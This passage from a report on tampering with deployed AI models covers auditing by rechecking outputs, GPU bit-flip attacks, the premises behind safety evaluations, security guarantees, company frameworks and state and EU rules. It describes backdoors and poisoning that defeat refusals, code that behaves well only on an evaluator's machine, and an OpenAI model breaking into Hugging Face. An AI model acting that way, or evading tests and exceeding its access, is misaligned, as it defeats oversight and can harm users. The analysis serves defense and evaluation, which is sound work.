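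How likely that is depends on the sample. If the auditor rechecks a random share p of replies and m of them are wrong because of the tampering, the chance of rechecking at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If an auditor checks a random 1% of replies, the chance of catching at least one altered reply is 63% when 100 have been altered and about 10% when ten have. An attacker who needs to alter only one reply would escape detection 99% of the time. The provider also must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

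Unlike scanning for backdoors, rechecking doesn't require the auditor to guess the trigger, because a real user has already supplied it. Liu and Tsai cite a version that uses a compact digest of the model's internal numbers to detect a different model, lower precision or an altered prompt. An altered chat template would count as an altered prompt. But every method here needs the genuine weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone the developer trusts, can check it.

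### Flipped bits in graphics memory

Weights can also change in memory without anyone modifying a file. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows packed closely together. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from neighboring rows until some of their bits flip. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before anyone showed it on a separate graphics processor.

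Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker has only ordinary user rights and takes turns with the victim on the same GPU, and that the victim has turned off error-correcting memory.

Even one of the eight flipped bits, among billions, can be enough to disrupt the model. The weights were 16-bit numbers, and five of the bits in each, called the exponent, set the number's size. Flipping the top bit of the exponent can multiply a weight by 65,536, so that 0.5 becomes 32,768. A weight that large outweighs the other values in any calculation that uses it.

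The researchers tried this on five well-known image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet50. A single flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. Such models normally classify between 56% and 80% of the standard test pictures correctly, so the damaged ones probably got almost none right.

An operator would notice a model that had stopped working, and could fix it by reloading the weights. A subtle change is harder to make, because the attacker has to flip particular bits and the chip largely determines which ones will flip. Earlier research cited in the GPUHammer paper put backdoors into models by flipping bits, but the paper's own experiments only destroyed accuracy.

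Later attacks are more worrying because GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge used flipped bits to gain control of the whole machine, after which an attacker could deliberately rewrite any weight. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced far more flips, though its comparison is for processors with error correction off.

| Attack | Processor | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
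| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting memory as the main defense. On these processors, it appears to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data. This can repair one flipped bit in the group and detect two, but three or more can cause a wrong repair. It would have corrected all eight of GPUHammer's bit flips, because each was in a different row and so in a different group. Turning it on reduces speed somewhat and uses about 6% of the memory.

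With so many more flips, some fall in the same group. On four types of processor, GPUThor produced two flipped bits in 387 groups and three flipped bits in two groups. Two flips in the same group normally stop the processor, which prevents wrong answers but takes the service down. With error correction on, the A6000 failed about once an hour, and recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes.

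Error correction does not stop every attack, however. After detecting a double error, the processor keeps running for about 10 milliseconds, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. The researchers exploited this delay, along with the rare triple errors, to take control of a machine with error correction on. Flipping bits directly in the weights looks like a poor way to change a model on such a machine, since nearly all the flips either get repaired or cause a crash. The more serious threat is an attacker who takes over the machine first and then changes the model.

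The team told NVIDIA on April 29, 2026, and kept the work private until August 25, when NVIDIA planned to release a security notice. Error correction is still worth turning on because it stops the weaker attacks, but not every customer can. The cloud provider from which the team rented three of its four processors didn't offer the setting. Not sharing a processor with strangers removes the easiest way for an attacker to get in.

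Neither study attacked the processors that run most large language models. Those processors use another type of memory, HBM. Laboratory tests cited in the GPUHammer paper also flipped bits in an older version, HBM2, after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with 10,000 for DDR4, a common type of computer memory. It is still unknown whether an attacker could do this from a program running on a server processor with error correction on.

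## What a safety evaluation assumes about the deployed model

Developers and outside evaluators test a model before its release. People then use some copy of it, perhaps months later and on a stranger's server. To call that copy safe because the model passed its tests, one has to accept four premises:

1. The tested package had the safety property in question, such as refusing to help with weapons.
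2. The deployed package matches the tested one in every part that affects behavior.
3. Nothing has changed since someone checked the match.
4. The tested package was not already compromised in a way that the tests miss.

If all four are true, the deployed model has the property too. The tests themselves are evidence only for the first premise.

Strictly speaking, the first premise makes the fourth unnecessary, because a package with a backdoor doesn't have the property. But evaluators can't observe the property directly, only that the model behaved well on the inputs they tried. It helps to distinguish ordinary gaps in testing from gaps an attacker has arranged, since more tests of the same kind will mostly narrow the ordinary ones.

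The chance that at least one of the four premises is false is no lower than the largest of their individual chances of being false, and no higher than the sum of those chances. If there is a 1% chance that the tests were misleading and a 10% chance that the deployed copy differs from the tested one in some important way, perfecting the tests would still leave a risk of at least 10%.

### The tested package had the property

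Some safety evaluations test whether a model is capable of helping with something harmful, and others test whether it refuses to. If a model knows too little biology to help with a weapon, editing its chat template won't change that. Giving it the knowledge would take further training or a different model. A model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it is easier to make harmful. HiddenLayer's graph backdoor, for example, made a small Llama model comply with most of the harmful requests that the original had refused.

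As models become more capable, arguments that they are safe have to rely more on how they tend to behave and less on what they are unable to do. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a developer's argument that its models won't commit serious sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later it will probably need several kinds of evidence, including evidence that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) already bases part of its argument about sabotage on alignment tests run before deployment. An edit to the weights after those tests could invalidate their results without making the model more capable.

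Evaluators also test versions that the public never gets. The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the part of the EU's AI Act that covers the most advanced models. Under its rules on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". This makes sense for measuring capability, because a model that fails at a task without restrictions is unlikely to succeed with them. But tests of that version provide little evidence of how often the public version refuses.

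Tampering breaks this assumption only if it affects the test itself. A dishonest provider can recognize test prompts and send them to a well-behaved model. Code in a pickle file can check which computer it is running on and leave the model unchanged on the evaluator's machine.

### The deployed package matches the tested one

A deployed model can have the same weights as the evaluated model and still give different answers. In tests by Fogel and colleagues, an altered chat template alone made Llama 3.1 8B answer most questions wrongly. An added branch in the graph, a replaced method or a Python file from the repository can also change the answers without changing the weights.

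A hosted model also has parts that are not in the model package, such as the company's system message and the filters that check prompts and replies. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that have identical weights, but Fable 5 has filters that block more, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Comparing digests would identify them as the same model, but a test of how Fable 5 handles dangerous requests would be a poor guide to how Mythos 5 handles them.

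The deployed system can also differ from its description without any attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case, which led Anthropic to correct an earlier safety report. In a related incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was reachable this way for about two weeks without filters to block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. A check of the weights would presumably have passed throughout both incidents.

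A quantized copy can't exactly match the original model, so anyone who applies the original's safety evaluation to the copy has to argue that the differences don't matter. That argument is often reasonable if nobody has tampered with the original, but it can be badly wrong if an attacker prepared it. One of the Llama models that Egashira and colleagues altered refused most harmful requests until someone quantized it. Evaluating the quantized file itself avoids the need for this argument.

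The EU code lets a company carry a safety result over from a model it has already assessed to another that counts as "similarly safe or safer". To qualify, the new model must score no higher on certain light benchmarks, apart from minor differences. It must also have "no known differences" in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The drafters presumably had related models in mind, not tampered copies. A backdoored copy could easily pass, because its scores would hardly change and the company would not know about the backdoor.

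### Nothing has changed since the check

A check covers a package only as it was when checked. The uploader Mir2k published GGUF models with clean templates and replaced the templates a few days later. A user who reviewed the repository before the change and downloaded it again by name afterward would have received the altered version. An attacker can also register an abandoned account name or swap a file on the server's disk after the signature check.

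Most of these changes are preventable. Specifying an exact commit protects against later uploads, and checking each block of the file as the server reads it protects against swaps on the disk. Changes in memory are harder to prevent because they happen after the last check on the file.

The EU code also requires companies to keep their safety reports current. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update its report if it has reason to believe that the old justification no longer holds, for instance because the model's capabilities or propensities have changed. Both duties depend on the company knowing about the change, so a secret edit triggers neither until somebody discovers it.

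### The tested package was not already compromised

If an insider edits the weights before the evaluation, every later check that the deployed model matches the evaluated one will pass. The developer tests, signs and serves the altered model, and an attestation confirms that the servers are running exactly that model. The same is true if an attacker poisoned the training data, or if the developer started from someone else's model that already had a backdoor.

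*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind, set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then writes exploitable bugs only when it recognizes American software. The bugs are rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes, and the company takes nine months to discover the poisoning. By then the agent has written so much code that companies and the government have to rebuild years of software. The scale of the scenario is speculative, but none of the checks on files would have caught the problem, because the official model itself was poisoned.

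Scanning the weights for backdoors is the main remaining defense. Microsoft's scanner caught most backdoors that produced a fixed reply, but the backdoor in the scenario has a trigger that depends on meaning, and such triggers are much harder to find.

### Which guarantee stops which tampering

The table assumes that the attacker alters the package after the developer has signed it, and that the user checks the signature against the right key. Attestation means that a system measures the whole package and all the serving software, and the user compares the result with the tested version. Behavioral testing means ordinary tests on the deployed copy. "Partly" means the guarantee stops some cases.

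| Tampering | Inert format | Scan | Signature on weights | Signature on whole package | Attestation | Behavioral testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Changed computation graph | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Changed chat template | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Edited weights | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
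| Original prepared to misbehave when quantized | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change in memory | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

An inert format such as safetensors stops code from running when the model loads only if the user also refuses Python files from the repository. The format cannot store a computation graph, so the architecture comes from somewhere else, which may be an untrusted source. A signature on a pickle file that holds the weights would reveal code added to that file, but not code in another file. With GGUF, a signature on the file also covers the chat template.

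Testing gets a "Yes" only for quantization, because the published attacks need no trigger, and even then someone has to test the quantized copy. Attestation helps a little against tampering in memory, since a protected environment keeps the server's administrators out, but it doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running software.

The signature columns show more protection than most users have. A volunteer's GGUF conversion usually has no signature from the developer, so its users can only scan the file, compare templates and run tests. If an attacker tampered with the package before the developer signed it, every "Yes" in the signature and attestation columns becomes a "No".

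### One company or many hands

A developer that serves its own model can keep every step from training to deployment inside one organization, but open weights may pass through a hub, a converter, someone who fine-tunes them and a hosting company. An evaluator who tested the developer's release has tested the model only as it was before those steps, so the assumption that the tested and deployed packages match has to hold at each one.

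Open weights also have an advantage, because outsiders can check them. Anyone can download the original, compare digests, read the template and subtract one set of weights from the other. Someone who uses a closed model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a company's servers) receives only answers and, without attestation, can't tell whether the current model is the one described in an earlier safety report.

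Serving a model through an API removes several attacks. Users don't load any model files, so a malicious pickle file can't reach their computers, and they can't pick a fake repository or a poisoned conversion by mistake. The remaining risk comes from the company's employees and from the build systems that convert, optimize and install the model. Far fewer people can tamper with the model, but a successful change could reach every user at once.

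Build systems are a realistic target. Attackers published malicious software through Ultralytics' real release process, and OpenAI's agents got a false software image stored under a trusted name on the company's network.

Even careful companies have difficulty guarding against tampering by their own employees. Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024, included in its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), called for records of where software packages came from and for more than one person to approve access to the weights. The stated purpose of the access rule was to reduce the risk of theft, but it would also make it harder for one employee to edit a model alone. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the threats its security standard at the time had to stop. According to *Anthropic's August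 2026 Risk Report*, part of the company's monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

The exchange is probably a good one for most users, since a large developer can protect its servers better than they can vet a stranger's upload. But they have only the company's word that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

### What the companies promise

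Company frameworks pay a lot of attention to securing model weights, but mostly against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, counts 11 company policies that cover weight security, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many frameworks refer to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the research institute RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models*. Each level is defined by how capable an attacker the protection should stop. Banerjee and Aarne classify the report as work on confidentiality and argue that nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity.

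Google DeepMind (2025) explained that its security measures "help prevent unauthorized actors from exfiltrating model weights", since someone with the weights can remove most safeguards. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its protocols for severe risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, reports that the company raised the standard for misuse risks to a new "Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Measures against insiders should also make unauthorized edits harder, even if theft is the main concern.

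Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the security goal as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's current policy goes further and recommends protection against "unauthorized access to or modification of models (including via stolen or modified model weights)". Anthropic expects this to require roughly RAND's SL4, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. In the same policy, Anthropic also asks developers of models that can automate research to account for employees who modify a model without permission.

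However, these passages are in the column of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The column of the company's own plans doesn't mention modified weights. It does call for keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders and for training that departs from the published principles for its models. Such logs might well catch an unauthorized edit, so the company's plans may be closer to the recommendations in practice than their wording suggests.

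Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". That promise protects users only if the model they use is the one whose risks OpenAI assessed. Checking that it is the same model would have to combine security and model reporting, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers in separate chapters. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had concluded that its next model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another of its models had broken into Hugging Face.

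Protection against theft also gives some protection against tampering, because both kinds of attacker need access. Limits on outgoing data are a strong defense against a thief, who has to move a very large file out, but they don't stop someone who edits the weights in place. Such an edit can be as small as the few thousand numbers in Tanveer's backdoor. Encryption stops an outsider from reading a stolen file, but it doesn't protect against an employee who legitimately has the key.

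### What the laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires some developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue over $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must comply with their own frameworks, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of security.

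The version of the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) introduced in January, which rewrites the state's RAISE Act, has the same phrase and asks for a description "in detail". Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the bill, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

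Both texts leave large gaps in their coverage of the kinds of tampering in the table. They define a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". A chat template, a computation graph and a filter are not numerical parameters, so the clause doesn't cover them. The duty applies only to "unreleased" weights, so it ends when a developer publishes them. Someone who only converts a published model hasn't trained anything, so they aren't a frontier developer.

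The rules on reporting incidents are even narrower. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that found a backdoor in its flagship model before anyone got hurt would apparently not have to report it under that clause. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

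Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The report can be part of a system card, the document on capabilities and risks that usually accompanies a release. It must include the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments. Neither state requires a digest or anything else that would identify the tested package. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably cover a company that didn't know its model had been tampered with.

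Companies that sign the EU code commit to security against risks "that could arise from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The list doesn't mention alteration, but the commitment may still cover it, because an attacker needs access to alter a model and the code is meant to be read in light of its purpose. Several of the code's detailed measures would help against tampering. Companies should do background checks on people who may get "read or write access" to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. They should also keep a register of every place where the weights are stored and reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering".

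The code recommends "attested trusted execution environments", which can show what model a server is running. But the stated purpose is to prevent unauthorized access to the weights while they are in use, so a company could follow the recommendation without telling users which model answered them. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than some openly available one, and it ends once the company publishes the weights.

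The EU code comes closest to requiring evidence that the deployed model matches the tested one. A company's report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions the company makes available, how their safety measures and risks differ, and the system prompt. A difference like the one between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have belonged in this report. But the report is the company's own description, and the code doesn't require the company to show that the servers run what it describes.

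### How much tampering matters

There is still a case for paying little attention to tampering with weights. Even Banerjee and Aarne, who want governments to do more about AI integrity, consider poisoned training data the main threat. Poisoning doesn't require a break-in. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also describe a researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data, and users could then bypass some of the model's safeguards.

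Ordinary misuse and ordinary failures also have a much longer record than tampering. The attackers that researchers have caught on public hubs mostly wanted control of computers. A criminal who wants harmful answers from an open model can remove the refusals from their own copy and doesn't need to tamper with anyone else's. The model that broke into Hugging Face was OpenAI's own, with reduced safeguards, and there is no suggestion that anyone had tampered with it. On this view, a company with a limited budget should spend it on training, testing and monitoring for misuse.

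The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone has searched public models for edited weights, and most tools would miss them. The break-in at Hugging Face can also be read as evidence of risk, because the agents obtained tokens that would have let them replace other people's models. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the likely attackers, along with states, insiders and terrorists.

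Tampering is also worth treating separately from flaws in training. Poisoned data has to survive the developer's filters, the later stages of training and the safety tests, but someone who edits the finished model after the tests avoids all three. Better training and more thorough testing therefore can't make up for failing to guard against such edits.

Attackers are also likely to gain more from tampering in the future. Banerjee and Aarne consider deliberate attempts to make a model less capable unlikely at present, but they expect this to change as weapons programs and governments become dependent on AI. A backdoor in a model that writes most of a country's software would be far more useful to a spy agency than one in a chatbot.

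AI control assumes that a model may be compromised, and proposals for it include monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions. This can work whether the harmful actions result from an edit to the model, poisoned data or a user with bad intentions. It helps less against a model that gives slightly wrong answers, which a monitor may have no reason to block.

For the largest closed models, the skeptics are probably right to rank tampering below other risks today, because reaching the weights on a developer's servers takes a serious intrusion or a trusted insider. Tampering is a much more practical concern for a converted copy of an open model, because the attacker only has to upload a file. Signing a package, comparing a template and testing the file that will actually run take little work compared with training or evaluating a model, so these basic precautions are worthwhile even if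 a company ranks other risks higher.
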